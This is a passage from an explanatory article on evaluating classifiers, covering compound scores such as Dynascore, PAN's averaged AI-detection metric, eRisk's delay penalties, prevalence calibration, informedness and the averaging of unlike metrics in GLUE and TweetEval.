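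The cost changes with prevalence because precision does, although they also present the formula as not directly dependent on prevalence. If abuse fell to 1% of messages and A kept its error rates, A's cost per abusive message would rise from 2.4 to about 4.1.

Speech researchers have used published costs for years, and Ferrer knows of no other field where expected cost is standard. *The FFSVC 2020 Evaluation Plan* (2020), for a contest on recognising speakers by voice, makes expected cost the primary metric. The organisers set the costs of both types of error to 1 and the prevalence to 1%. A reader who disagrees with these values can replace them and calculate a new score. The contest ranked systems by the cost at each system's best threshold, so the ranking didn't measure whether entrants could choose a good threshold.

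### Exchange rates between unlike criteria

Evaluators sometimes want to include speed, memory or running costs in a score, which precision and recall don't measure. Combining these with error rates requires an exchange rate, which is how much of one criterion someone would give up to gain a unit of another.

Money is often the easiest common unit. If a false alarm costs the platform $1 and a miss costs $10, A's errors cost 12 cents per message and B's cost 20.2 cents. B is cheaper overall only if A costs more than 8.2 cents per message more to run than B.

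*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) suggests asking users for such rates directly, for instance how much they would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. One could also infer the rates from the models people choose, though the paper warns that usage figures are rarely public and that people may choose without complete information.

Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, estimated exchange rates from the models' own results. Dynaboard was an evaluation platform from Facebook AI that ranked models by a compound score called the Dynascore. It borrowed the marginal rate of substitution from economics, which is the rate at which a consumer would trade one good for another and be equally satisfied. For each metric, the method has three steps:

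1. Sort the models by performance, such as F1.
2. For each pair of neighbours, divide the difference in the metric by the difference in performance, ignoring the sign.
3. Average the results to get the exchange rate.

The score is then:

Dynascore = sum over metrics of (weight × metric value / exchange rate)

Performance has an exchange rate of 1 and a default weight of one half. Throughput, memory saved, fairness and robustness share the other half equally. Fairness here means the share of predictions that stay the same after the evaluators swap names or gendered words, and robustness is a similar measure for typing errors and paraphrases. Ma and colleagues gave performance half the weight because equal weights would favour useless models that are fast and small.

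The default weights didn't fully prevent this. The sentiment leaderboard included a baseline that always predicted the most common class:

| Model | F1 | Fairness | Robustness | Dynascore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 94.08 | 79.21 | 71.31 |
| Majority baseline | 35.93 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 57.94 |
| FastText | 53.32 | 78.52 | 65.82 | 57.39 |

The baseline got a higher weighted score than FastText, a simple trained classifier, even though its F1 was 17 points lower. The baseline ignores the text, so its answer never changes when the text does, and it gets perfect scores for fairness and robustness. After conversion and weighting, these two metrics gave it a lead of about 9.0 points, slightly more than the 8.7 it lost on F1. Ma and colleagues attributed the result to FastText's sensitivity to altered text.

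The exchange rates depend heavily on which models are compared. Recalculating them from the published table gives a rate of about 1.9 points of F1 for one point of fairness before weighting, or 2.5 if the majority baseline is left out. One pair of models, RoBERTa and T5, accounts for more than 60% of the exchange rate for memory, because their F1 scores were only half a point apart and the method divides by that difference.

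The method also treats the difference between DeBERTa and RoBERTa as a trade-off between F1 and fairness, even though DeBERTa beat RoBERTa on both. Differences between existing models reflect what developers built, which may be far from what any user wants. Ma and colleagues describe the default rates as a starting point and let users change the weights. In their example, shifting weight to throughput and memory moved FastText from last place to third of seven.

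### A plain average of metrics at PAN

PAN, a series of contests on text forensics, uses a plain average. In its AI-detection task, a system reads a text and gives a score for how likely it is that a machine wrote it. A score of exactly 0.5 counts as declining to answer. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) defines the overall score as:

mean = (AUC + (1 − Brier score) + C@1 + F1 + F0.5u) / 5

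C@1 is a version of accuracy that gives unanswered texts the average accuracy of the others. F0.5u is an F-beta score with a beta of 0.5 that counts unanswered texts as misses.

The 2025 contest used the same five metrics, averaged over several sets of texts. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, list the error rates beside the mean but leave them out of the ranking. Two neighbouring systems show the effect:

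| Rank | Team | Mean | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Huang | 0.870 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 22 | Titze | 0.865 | 0.131 | 0.196 |

Huang's detector labelled every human-written text as machine-written, yet it ranked above a detector that correctly identified 87% of them. About 70% of the test texts were machine-written, and some sets had no human texts, so flagging everything gave an F1 of 0.906. The detector's AUC of 0.864 suggests that its scores were informative but its threshold was badly placed. A school that used it as submitted would accuse every student, though changing the threshold could probably fix this.

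An equally weighted average also gives the metrics unequal influence on the ranking. Across the 24 submitted systems, AUC ranged from 0.591 to 0.995, while F0.5u ranged only from 0.827 to 0.993. AUC could therefore change a system's rank much more than F0.5u could.

Three of the five metrics, C@1, F1 and F0.5u, depend on the same decisions. Such overlap can change the winner. On the example platform, the average of precision and informedness is 0.723 for A and 0.768 for B. Informedness already includes recall, so adding recall as a third metric counts it twice and puts A ahead, 0.749 to 0.712. Someone who wants recall to count more can openly give it more weight instead of adding another metric that contains it.

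### The price of delay at eRisk

eRisk is a series of contests on detecting mental health risks from online posts, which *eRisk 2026* (2026) dates back to 2017. In its early-detection tasks, a system reads a user's posts in order and can raise an alert at any point. A correct alert is worth less if it comes late. The series' original measure, the early risk detection error or ERDE, gives each user a cost and averages over all users:

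- false alarm: a fixed cost
- miss: 1
- correct alert after k posts: 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o))
- correct rejection: 0

The number o is a deadline, usually 5 or 50 posts. At o = 5, the penalty for a correct alert is 0.02 after one post, 0.5 after five and 0.95 after eight, so an alert three posts past the deadline is almost as bad as no alert.

*A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) gives the false-alarm cost in the pilot task as 52 / 401, or about 0.13, which is the share of users with depression. The ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost was therefore about 7.7. The organisers based it on the class sizes, not on an estimate of how a false alarm would affect a user or a clinician. As with balanced accuracy, a rarer condition lowers the cost of each false alarm.

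These prices had a large effect in 2025. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, report results for 50 runs on 909 users, 102 of them with depression. They include the following two:

| Run | F1 | Median posts before a correct alert | ERDE, o = 5 | ERDE, o = 50 | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIT-SCIR, run 4 | 0.85 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Lotu-Ixa, run 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

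The two runs tie at the five-post deadline, although 85% of Lotu-Ixa's alerts were wrong, while HIT-SCIR's were mostly right but typically came three posts too late. Both scores are close to what a system could get without reading the posts. If the false-alarm cost was again the share of users with depression, which fits the published results, a system would score 0.11 by alerting on nobody and about 0.10 by alerting on everybody immediately.

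Parapar and colleagues list several weaknesses of ERDE, including the sudden rise in the penalty and the fact that a perfect system doesn't score 0. Since 2019, eRisk has also reported a latency-weighted F1:

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × (1 − median penalty)

penalty after k posts = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0078 × (k − 1))) − 1

Latency-weighted F1 multiplies F1 by a speed factor, which is 1 minus the median delay penalty for correct alerts. The penalty grows slowly and reaches one half after about 142 posts. The measure separates the two runs clearly, but it gives delay very little weight. The speed factor was at least 0.91 in 49 of the 50 runs, so the scores were nearly the same as F1. For a delay of eight posts, latency-weighted F1 takes off about 3%, while ERDE with a deadline of 5 treats the alert as a near-total failure. The right penalty depends on how quickly someone could act on an alert, and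 neither formula includes that information.

Weights like these can also affect how developers build systems. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) calls ERDE one of the most popular measures in the field and describes a training method designed to reduce it. The method penalises correct alerts heavily if they come after the deadline. A system trained this way will tend to raise alerts early, whether or not its users think earlier alerts are worth the extra mistakes.

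### Setting limits before ranking

In an average, a strong result on one metric can make up for an unacceptable result on another. Setting a limit prevents this. For example, evaluators can pick the detector with the highest recall among those with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. In the 2025 PAN results, this limit excludes 21 of the 24 systems, including Huang's detector. Of the remaining three, the one from Macko's team has the highest recall, 98.2%.

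On the example platform, only B meets a limit of 1%. Both detectors meet a limit of 2.5%, so A wins there. If the developers can adjust the thresholds, they should instead compare the detectors' recall at the limit.

A limit on the false alarm rate also sets a trade-off between errors, and an extreme one. False alarms within the limit carry no penalty, and no gain in recall can justify exceeding it. With 9,500 harmless messages, a 1% limit accepts a detector with 95 false alarms and 200 misses but rejects one with 96 false alarms and 50 misses. This makes sense if the limit reflects a real constraint, such as a contract or the number of appeals that staff can handle. If it is just a round number, evaluators should check whether a slightly different limit would change which detector is chosen.

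### Showing the undominated models

Evaluators can also rule out some models without choosing weights. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Removing every dominated model leaves the undominated set, also called the Pareto front. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has fewer misses and B has fewer false alarms. A detector with 120 misses and 250 false alarms would be removed, because A is better on both metrics.

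Only three of the 24 PAN systems, those of Macko, Liu and Huang, are undominated on the two error rates. The winning system has a false-positive rate of 0.6% and misses 1.8% of machine-written texts. Liu's has a slightly lower false-positive rate, 0.5%, but misses 12%. Huang's is undominated because it is the only system with a miss rate of zero. Any program that flags everything is also undominated unless another one catches every positive item, so the undominated set is most useful after evaluators have applied limits.

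Some undominated models are not the best choice at any cost ratio. Suppose a third detector has 160 misses and 130 false alarms on the platform's messages. Neither A nor B dominates it, but it costs less than A only when r is below 1.2 and less than B only when r is above 2.75, so either A or B is cheaper at every ratio. If only the total cost of errors matters, the platform can remove this detector as well.

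The undominated set also grows as evaluators add metrics, because each new metric gives a model another chance to be the best at something. With ten metrics, the set may include nearly every model.

### Publishing the weights and testing them

Anyone who publishes a compound score should also publish its formula, weights, rescaling endpoints and component scores, so that readers can recalculate it with their own weights. Readers also benefit from knowing how far the weights can move before the winner changes. On the example platform, the winner under the raw weighted sum changes at a recall weight of 0.575. A team that chose 0.6 should therefore say that a slightly lower weight would make A lose, whereas a team at 0.8 could lower the weight much further without changing the winner.

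With many metrics, evaluators can draw thousands of sets of weights from a plausible range and count how often each model wins. If the recall weight is drawn uniformly from 0.4 to 0.8, A wins for 56% of the weights. This figure is the share of weights that favor A, not the probability that A is better. People with reasonable weights will disagree about the winner, so the evaluators should narrow the range or present both detectors. They should also try different rescaling methods, since the choice of method can change the winner even when the weights stay fixed.

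Better measurement won't remove all disagreement, because users want different things. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that no ranking can satisfy everyone. One person may prefer a large model with 95% accuracy and another a smaller one with 90%, and both can be right about their own needs. Error costs also differ between users, so a children's site may be right to choose A and a debating forum to choose B.

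Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend that leaderboards require developers to report practical figures, such as model size, energy efficiency and response time. Users could then set their own weights and filter out models that don't meet their requirements. For groups with similar needs, such as programmers of multiplayer games who need fast responses, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest a shared leaderboard with weights estimated for that group.

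## Scoring every task with the same metric

Evaluators often test models on several tasks to learn where a model does well or which model does best overall. The simplest approach is to use homogeneous metrics, meaning the same metric computed in the same way on every task, so that all the scores share a unit and a direction. Details such as which class counts as positive and which version of macro F1 is used must also be consistent.

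Tasks scored with the same metric can still differ in prevalence, number of classes, label quality, difficulty and error costs, and each of these can change a score or its meaning.

### How prevalence changes a score

Suppose detectors A and B run on three platforms, where abuse makes up 1%, 5% and 50% of messages. Their recall and false-positive rates are the same everywhere. At prevalence p:

F1 = 2 × p × recall / (p + p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

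A program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p).

| Prevalence | F1 of A | F1 of B | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

B has a much higher F1 than A at 1% prevalence, and A has a much higher F1 at 50%. The order switches at a prevalence of about 5.2%. B's F1 is higher at 50% than at 1%, but at 50% it is only slightly better than the F1 from flagging everything. Accuracy and MCC reverse in the same way. MCC is 0.46 for A and 0.66 for B at 1%, and 0.79 for A and 0.65 for B at 50%. Balanced accuracy is 0.889 for A and 0.799 for B at every prevalence.

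*Mathematical Characterization of Better-than-Random Multiclass Models* (Foulle, 2025) gives an extreme example of how much precision can depend on prevalence. A model classifies 999 of 1,000 positives and 999 of 1,000 negatives correctly, so its precision is 0.999. Copying every negative item a million times lowers the precision to 0.000998, although the model hasn't changed. Foulle concludes that a measure of the model's own quality should not depend on prevalence. That is reasonable when the goal is to measure the model itself. But the low precision is accurate for anyone who has to read the flagged items in the second dataset, because they would find about 1,000 false alarms for every hit.

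Prevalence in a test set often depends on how researchers collected the texts. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a dataset in which 14% of tweets are hateful, and points out that labelling only tweets with known hate words can inflate the figure. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues instead labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day, covering eight languages and four countries, and found that 0.7% were hateful on average.

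Tonneau and colleagues tested public hate speech detectors on these random tweets and on two more familiar kinds of test. They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, whose chance level equals the prevalence of hate speech. The detectors averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short texts written to test specific abilities, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. A reader who saw only the HateCheck figure would expect a much better detector than one who saw only the figure for random tweets.

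Prevalence explains only part of this drop. About a third of the 50 tweets that the best detectors scored highest in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Political hate was also more common on Twitter than in the academic datasets for two-thirds of the languages and countries. The random tweets therefore contained different kinds of hate, and non-hateful tweets that were harder to tell apart from hate. Both differences can change recall and the false-positive rate themselves.

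### Opitz's five properties

Opitz defines five properties that help to predict how a metric will behave when the data change:

- Monotonicity: another correct prediction never lowers the score, and another error never raises it.
- Class sensitivity: the effect of a prediction can depend on the classes involved.
- Class decomposability: the score is an unweighted mean of one score per class. The mean can be an ordinary, geometric or harmonic one.
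- Prevalence invariance: making a class larger or smaller, with the same proportions of each error within it, leaves the score unchanged.
- Chance correction: the number of classes alone determines a limit, well below 1, on what a guesser can expect to score.

Two of the metrics in Opitz's comparison are new here. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size. Cohen's kappa comes from research on agreement between annotators:

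kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Metric | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Macro recall (balanced accuracy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Macro precision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Macro F1, first version | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
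| Macro F1, second version | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Weighted F1 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| MCC and kappa | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

MCC is not monotonic with three classes, because an extra error can raise it, which can't happen with only two. Suppose a model labels 100 harmless messages correctly, calls another harmless message an insult and calls one insult harmless. Its MCC is −0.01. If we add a second insult, which the model calls a threat, MCC rises to 0.24 because the model has at least separated that message from the harmless ones.

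Metrics differ in how fully they correct for chance. With n classes, a guesser's macro F1 is at most 1/n, and it reaches that value only if the guesses match the true class shares. Every guesser's macro recall is 1/n on average. MCC and kappa are the most convenient for comparing tasks because every guesser scores 0 on them, whatever the number of classes.

Only macro recall has all five properties, but Opitz does not call it the best metric, because the right choice depends on the use. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2022) proves that no two-class metric can have all three of another set of desirable properties: monotonicity, the same expected score for every guesser, and a simple conversion into a mathematical distance. People comparing classifiers rarely need the conversion into a distance, so the theorem is not a reason to avoid informedness or MCC.

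### Recalculating scores at one prevalence

A metric without prevalence invariance can acquire it through prevalence calibration. (This is unrelated to the calibration of probabilities.) Opitz rescales the confusion matrix so that all classes are the same size, then calculates the metric as usual. For detector A, the 500 abusive messages become 5,000 and the 9,500 harmless ones also become 5,000:

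| True class | A flags | A passes |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Not abusive | 105 | 4,895 |

A's accuracy is now 0.889, the same as its balanced accuracy. Weighted F1 becomes the first version of macro F1, and kappa ranks models in the same order as macro recall.

The classes don't have to be equal. Siblini and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, recalculate precision at any chosen reference prevalence p₀ by weighting the false alarms:

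calibrated precision = hits / (hits + w × false alarms)

w = p × (1 − p₀) / (p₀ × (1 − p))

Adjusting A's results from a prevalence of 5% to a reference prevalence of 1% gives each false alarm a weight of 5.21, so the 200 false alarms count as 1,042 and F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.41. The same calculation works for whole precision-recall curves. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which studies sparse autoencoders (a tool for finding features inside language models), also uses F1 at a fixed prevalence.

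Siblini and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. When they lowered prevalence from 50% to 0.1% and kept the distribution within each class the same, ordinary F1 changed greatly, while calibrated F1 barely changed. When they instead made the classes harder to separate and varied prevalence at random, calibrated scores fell smoothly, while ordinary scores fluctuated.

The choice of reference prevalence can change which classifier scores higher. At a reference of 50%, A has an F1 of 0.88 and B has 0.75, but at 1%, A has 0.41 and B has 0.66. Siblini and colleagues saw the same effect when they ranked 30 models on each of more than 600 datasets. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, the rankings from metrics calibrated to 50% were closer to the AUC rankings than to those from the same metrics without calibration. A reference of 50% is therefore a poor default for rare classes.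 They suggest using the average prevalence in past data to monitor a system over time, and the lowest prevalence that seems likely to show the worst case for a planned launch.

Ferrer objects to comparing F-beta across datasets with different class proportions, because a change in prevalence changes the weight of each error, which in effect changes the metric. One could recalculate F-beta at a fixed prevalence, but Ferrer considers this not worth the trouble given the metric's other faults. The alternative is expected cost, calculated with the same costs and prevalence on every dataset.

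The choice of prevalence makes a large difference. With r = 10 and each platform's own prevalence, A's normalised expected cost is 0.41 at 1%, 0.24 at 5% and 2.02 at 50%. The last figure is so high because flagging everything has a very low expected cost when half of the messages are abusive. With prevalence fixed at 1%, A's normalised expected cost is 0.41 on all three platforms.

Ferrer also shows that with two classes, normalised expected cost depends on the cost ratio and the prevalence only through one number:

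α = r × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

A cost ratio of 10 at 5% prevalence gives the same metric as a ratio of about 52 at 1%. When α is 1, normalised expected cost equals 1 minus informedness. Using informedness on every dataset is therefore one case of Ferrer's method, with α set to 1 by convention rather than based on actual error costs.

All of these methods assume that only the class sizes differ, so they can correct for a test set with too many hateful tweets but not for one whose negatives are too easy.

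### Correcting for chance

The number of classes also changes what a score means. A balanced accuracy of 0.6 is close to guessing with two classes but far above it with ten. The usual correction puts chance at 0 and perfection at 1:

corrected score = (score − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

For balanced accuracy with n classes, the chance level is 1/n, and the formula becomes the version of informedness that Foulle recommends:

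informedness = (n × balanced accuracy − 1) / (n − 1)

A balanced accuracy of 0.6 then becomes 0.20 with two classes, 0.40 with three and 0.56 with ten.

With other metrics, the result can depend on which guesser sets the chance level. A's accuracy of 0.970 has at least four plausible corrections:

| Guesser | Guesser's accuracy | A's corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0.950 | 0.40 |
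| Flags 5% at random, matching the prevalence | 0.905 | 0.68 |
| Flags 6% at random, matching A | 0.896 | 0.71 |
| Flags half at random | 0.500 | 0.94 |

The third row is Cohen's kappa. Informedness avoids the choice, because all four guessers have an expected score of 0.

The form of the correction matters as well, so a description of scores as "corrected for chance" is incomplete without the formula. Perspective, a toxicity detector available to developers online, had an average precision of 42.9% on the random tweets from India and 12.3% on those from the United States. The chance level is the share of tweets that were hateful, about 1.7% in India and 0.5% in the United States. Dividing each score by its chance level gives about 25 in both countries, which suggests that Perspective performed equally well in both. The formula above gives 0.42 for India and 0.12 for the United States, which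 suggests that it did much better in India.

### A model that knows half the answers

Vickers and colleagues argue for informedness as the common metric, and test it with simulated models that know a share k of the answers and guess the rest in proportion to the class shares. The expected accuracy is:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × sum of squared class shares

When k is 0.5, the expected scores are:

| Task | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Informedness |
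|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal classes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Two classes, 95% and 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Three equal classes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 100 equal classes | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.50 |

The researchers ran such a model on GQA, a collection of questions about images. Accuracy was about 0.75 on questions with two possible answers and much closer to 0.5 on a type with many possible answers. Informedness and MCC stayed near 0.5 on both, and even on a question type with only 46 examples. Someone comparing the accuracies would have concluded that the model was better at the questions with two possible answers.

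This clearly illustrates what informedness measures but is weak evidence that informedness suits real models. The simulated model behaves in exactly the way informedness is designed to detect, whereas real models have partial knowledge and do better on some classes than others.

The metrics diverge when a model performs unevenly across answers. Vickers and colleagues also tested a real model on KVQA, which asks questions about people in photographs. On questions that need one fact, with 5,336 possible answers, the model had an accuracy of 66.9% and an informedness of 64.6%, but a macro F1 of only 10.8%, because it was good at common answers and poor at rare ones. The researchers consider the low macro F1 unfair, but it would be more useful than the other two scores to someone who needs the rare answers.

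A corrected score can also hide a class that the model never identifies. In an example from Foulle, a model gets 5 of 9 items right on a test with three equally sized classes, but never identifies the first class. Its informedness is 0.33, well above chance. Opitz suggests the geometric mean of the recalls for people who need good performance on every class, and in this example it would be 0.

"Informedness" is also ambiguous when there are more than two classes. One way to calculate it is to score each class against the rest and average the results. The formula that Foulle attributes to Powers weights each class by its prevalence, whereas the one in Vickers and colleagues weights it by how often the model predicts it. Suppose 98% of messages are harmless, 1% are threats and 1% are insults. A model identifies every threat and insult, but labels each harmless message as one or the other at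 random. Weighting by prevalence gives 0.01, weighting by predictions gives 0.51, and Foulle's own formula gives 0.50. Foulle objects that weighting by prevalence can give a score near 0 to a model that is far from guessing. A platform that has to handle the false alarms might think 0.01 is about right.

### DistilBERT on GLUE

For a test on established tasks, Vickers and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on each of the nine tasks in GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Two of the results show what informedness adds:

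| Task | Accuracy | Informedness |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive or negative? | 90.5 | 81.0 |
| RTE: does one text follow from another? | 57.6 | 14.7 |

The two classes are nearly equal in size in both tasks, so informedness is close to 2 × accuracy − 1 and adds almost no information. It makes the scores easier to interpret, though. With an accuracy of 57.6%, a model can seem to have solved more than half the task, but its informedness of 14.7% makes it obvious that it is not much better than guessing.

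Two other rows can't be right. With two classes, the definitions imply:

accuracy − informedness = (1 − prevalence) × miss rate + prevalence × false-positive rate

The right-hand side is 0 only if the model makes no errors. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the published accuracy and informedness are both 77.4. A model with 77.4% accuracy makes many errors, so its informedness must be below 77.4.

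On WNLI, a small test of resolving pronouns, the published accuracy is 56.3% and the published informedness is −43.1%. That informedness means that recall and specificity add up to 56.9%. Accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so it could reach 56.3% only if one class held about 99% of the items. Guessing by class frequency would then have scored at least 98%, but it scored 51.8% in the same experiment.

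Vickers and colleagues treat the WNLI result as a success for informedness, because GLUE's creators had warned that models that memorise training examples can do badly on the task's development set. The warning may well be correct, but this figure can't support it. The published averages over all nine tasks include both faulty rows, so they are also unreliable.

### Label errors and difficulty

No choice of formula removes the effect of wrong labels. Suppose annotators mislabel 1% of the items in each class, and a detector makes no real mistakes at all. Measured against those labels, it would score:

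| True prevalence | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Balanced accuracy is unaffected by prevalence only when the labels are correct. If 100 of 10,000 messages are abusive and 1% of the labels in each class are wrong, 99 abusive messages keep the right label and 99 harmless ones are labelled abusive. Half of the messages labelled abusive are therefore harmless, and a perfect detector is scored as missing all of them.

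Labels are hard to get right for this kind of text. Three annotators classed the tweets from Tonneau and colleagues as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them. The remaining 6.6% is more than nine times the share of hateful tweets. Disagreement was also more common among the hateful tweets that the detectors missed, so some of those misses may have debatable labels.

Tasks differ in difficulty even when their labels are perfect. If a model has an informedness of 0.8 on film reviews and 0.4 on sarcasm, sarcasm may be harder, and 0.4 could be the better achievement. Comparing several models on the same tasks helps, because they all classify the same texts. A human score on each task would also help show how much room there is for improvement.

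### When the common metric is wrong for a task

*Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) distinguishes the structural properties of a metric, such as monotonicity and a constant baseline, from properties that reflect the needs of an application. A metric can have excellent structural properties and still weight errors in a way that no user of the classifier would accept. Informedness, for instance, ranks A above B on all three example platforms, although B has a lower error cost on the 1% platform for any cost ratio below about 9.4.

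Even a use that seems made for the common metric can turn out to need something else. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider "judges", which are classifiers that label the responses of other AI models so that developers can compare how often each model breaks a rule. If a share x of responses truly break it, the judge measures:

measured share = recall × x + false-positive rate × (1 − x)

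When the true share differs between two models, the difference the judge measures equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's informedness. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, against 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

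The argument leaves out random variation, which false alarms increase. Suppose A and B each judge two models that break a rule in 1% and 2% of responses, with 2,000 responses from each model. A measures a larger difference on average, 0.78 percentage points against B's 0.60. But A's results also vary more, so it ranks the models correctly about 92% of the time, compared with about 96% for B. Balanced accuracy would still favor A, which is the worse judge in this case. If the models broke the rule in 20% and 30% of responses instead, A would be the better judge.

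The simulation seldom produced cases like this. It drew recall and the false-positive rate evenly between 0 and 1, so half of its judges were worse than guessing and very few had false-positive rates as low as B's. Its models broke the rule in 1% to 50% of responses. The results are therefore little help in choosing between two good judges of rare behaviour.

The main reply to the objection is that evaluators can report a common metric beside each task's own. Vickers and colleagues recommend reporting informedness alongside accuracy and F1, and Collot and colleagues advise inspecting the confusion matrix as well. This takes almost no extra work, because all of these figures come from the same counts.

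The reply works as long as readers use the two columns for different purposes. The common metric can show on which tasks a model does little better than guessing, as with DistilBERT on RTE. Evaluators should choose a model for each task using that task's own metric, ideally one based on its error costs. If they choose from the common column alone, the objection applies in full, even if they also report other metrics.

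## Why scores from different metrics cannot be compared or averaged directly

Benchmarks with many tasks usually present results as a table, with a row for each model, a column for each task and an average at the end. People misread these tables in three ways. They infer a model's strengths and weaknesses by comparing its scores on two tasks, they compare models evaluated on different tests, and they rank models by an average of scores in different units.

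### How GLUE and TweetEval score their tasks

GLUE is the best-documented case. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled nine language tasks from existing datasets and mostly kept each task's customary metric:

| Task | What the model decides | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | MCC |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, as a number | Mean of two correlations, Pearson and Spearman |
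| MRPC, QQP | Whether two sentences or questions mean the same | Mean of accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | Mean accuracy on two test sets |
| SST-2, QNLI, RTE, WNLI | Various two-class questions | Accuracy |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted and true similarities follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings agree. GLUE multiplies every score by 100, and a model's overall score is the unweighted mean of its nine task scores.

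Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) kept GLUE's equal-weight averaging in its harder successor, *SuperGLUE*, explaining that they lacked "a fair criterion" for giving some tasks more weight than others.

TweetEval applies the same approach to a benchmark made up entirely of classification tasks. Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020), in *TweetEval*, collected seven tasks on tweets, kept the original metrics and averaged them:

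- emoji, emotion, hate speech and offensive language: macro F1 over all classes
- irony: F1 of the ironic class only
- stance on an issue: mean of the F1 scores for "in favour" and "against", leaving out the neutral class
- sentiment: macro recall

These benchmarks no longer separate the strongest models. By July 2019, the best GLUE score had passed estimated human performance, and Hugging Face's *Metric Card for GLUE* notes that researchers no longer consider the tasks challenging. Researchers still use the tasks for smaller comparisons. *StructFormer* (2024) uses six GLUE tasks to compare newly trained models with BERT, a language model from 2018. *Improving In-Context Learning with Small Language Model Ensembles* (2024) uses CoLA to compare a prompted Llama 3 model with much smaller ones.

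Newer datasets follow the same pattern. *QFrCoLA* (2025), a Quebec French counterpart of CoLA, reports both accuracy and MCC for eight large language models. *SuperTweetEval* (2023) is a collection of social media tasks.

### Reading one model's scores as strengths and weaknesses

The largest version of BERT scored 65.1 on WNLI, a test of resolving pronouns, and 60.5 on CoLA, a test of judging grammar. These scores don't show that it is better at pronouns than at grammar, because the tests use different metrics. WNLI uses accuracy, and always giving its most common answer also scores 65.1, so BERT's result there is no evidence of any skill. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

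CoLA scores look low partly because they are reported as MCC. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced the dataset and reported both accuracy and MCC for each model. The best model had an accuracy of 0.772 and an MCC of 0.341 on the same sentences. When five linguistics PhD students judged 200 sentences, their majority answer matched 87% of the labels, but its MCC was 0.713.

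Comparing a score with other results on the same task is more informative. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, paid non-experts to label up to 500 items per GLUE task after practising on 20 examples, and used the majority answer of five people. The table compares them with the system that led GLUE in Wang, Bi and colleagues (2019), in *StructBERT*, a group of models built on a variant of BERT:

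| Task and metric | StructBERT system | Non-expert humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, MCC | 69.2 | 66.4 | +2.8 |
| QQP, F1 | 74.4 | 59.5 | +14.9 |
| RTE, accuracy | 87.3 | 93.6 | −6.3 |
| WNLI, accuracy | 89.7 | 95.9 | −6.2 |
| SST-2, accuracy | 97.1 | 97.8 | −0.7 |

The system beat the human annotators on the two tasks where it scored lowest and trailed them on the tasks where it scored high. People can score higher than these annotators did, however. The PhD students did better on CoLA, and Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched QQP's labels.

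Gains in different metrics can't be compared directly either. The StructBERT paper calls its 4.8-point MCC improvement over BERT on CoLA its most significant one. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, and for models that label that share as acceptable, 4.8 points of MCC equal only about 2 points of accuracy.

The paper's conclusion still holds when the scores share a unit. In an experiment with smaller models, the researchers used accuracy for CoLA, as they did for the other classification tasks. StructBERT scored 4.9 points higher than BERT on CoLA and at most 1.3 points higher on the other four tasks. Without the word-order training, most of the CoLA gain disappeared.

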